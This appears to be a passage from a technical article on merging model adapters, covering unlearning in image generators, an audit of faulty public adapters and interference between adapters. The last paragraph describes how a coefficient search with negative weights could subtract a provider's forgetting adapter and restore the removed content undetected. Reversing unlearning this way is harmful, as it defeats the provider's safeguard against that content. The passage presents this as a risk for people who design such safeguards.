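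Lee and colleagues used TIES to combine image generators that had each unlearned one of twelve styles or objects. Unlearning the twelve in sequence had ruined the model, even for unrelated pictures. Unlearning each one separately, starting from the original weights, and then merging the results preserved more than any of the three other general remedies they tried, such as penalizing large updates. The merged model still retained unrelated concepts better than concepts similar to the unlearned ones. To protect the similar concepts, they removed the part of each training gradient that lay along the embeddings of related concepts. Combining this with the general remedies improved results further.

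The merging involved only forgetting updates, which often agree. Lee and colleagues found that deletions that redirect different concepts to the same substitute produce highly correlated updates, so a sign vote among them loses little. There is no similar reason to expect a task adapter's update to agree with them. Averaging is risky even among forgetting updates, because each deletion has to stay above its own sharp threshold. In the earlier experiment on document images, TIES also left in place more of the answers meant to be forgotten than MCU, which was designed for forgetting.

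### Ruling out faulty adapters

Some apparent harm comes from faulty adapter files. *Audit Before You Merge*, presented at ICML in 2026, examined adapters from public repositories. Some had been trained on a different, undisclosed version of the base model, and others contained updates close to zero. Including these faulty adapters inflated the measured interference by about 10 percentage points. For a second base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, two of the four candidate adapters failed the paper's checks.

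An adapter trained on another version of the base model may read and write directions that mean something slightly different in this one. A near-empty adapter does almost nothing when added, but in an average it takes a share of the weight without contributing any skill. The paper recommends checking before any merge that the base versions match and that the update has a meaningful size. The size check matters even more for a forgetting adapter, because an empty one would pass every test for harm to the task.

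Real interference remained after the audit. Adding four sound adapters at full strength lowered accuracy on a programming test by 18.3 points, more than the loss on mathematics reported earlier. These were ordinary adapters, so the figure doesn't measure the harm a forgetting adapter would cause.

The researchers also searched for the best coefficient for each adapter, allowing negative values. The best coefficient for the mathematics adapter was −0.5, so subtracting half of it worked better than adding any of it. If a customer included a forgetting adapter in the same search and judged the results only by task scores, they could end up subtracting that adapter too. That would strengthen the content the provider meant to remove, and the customer couldn't tell from the task scores.
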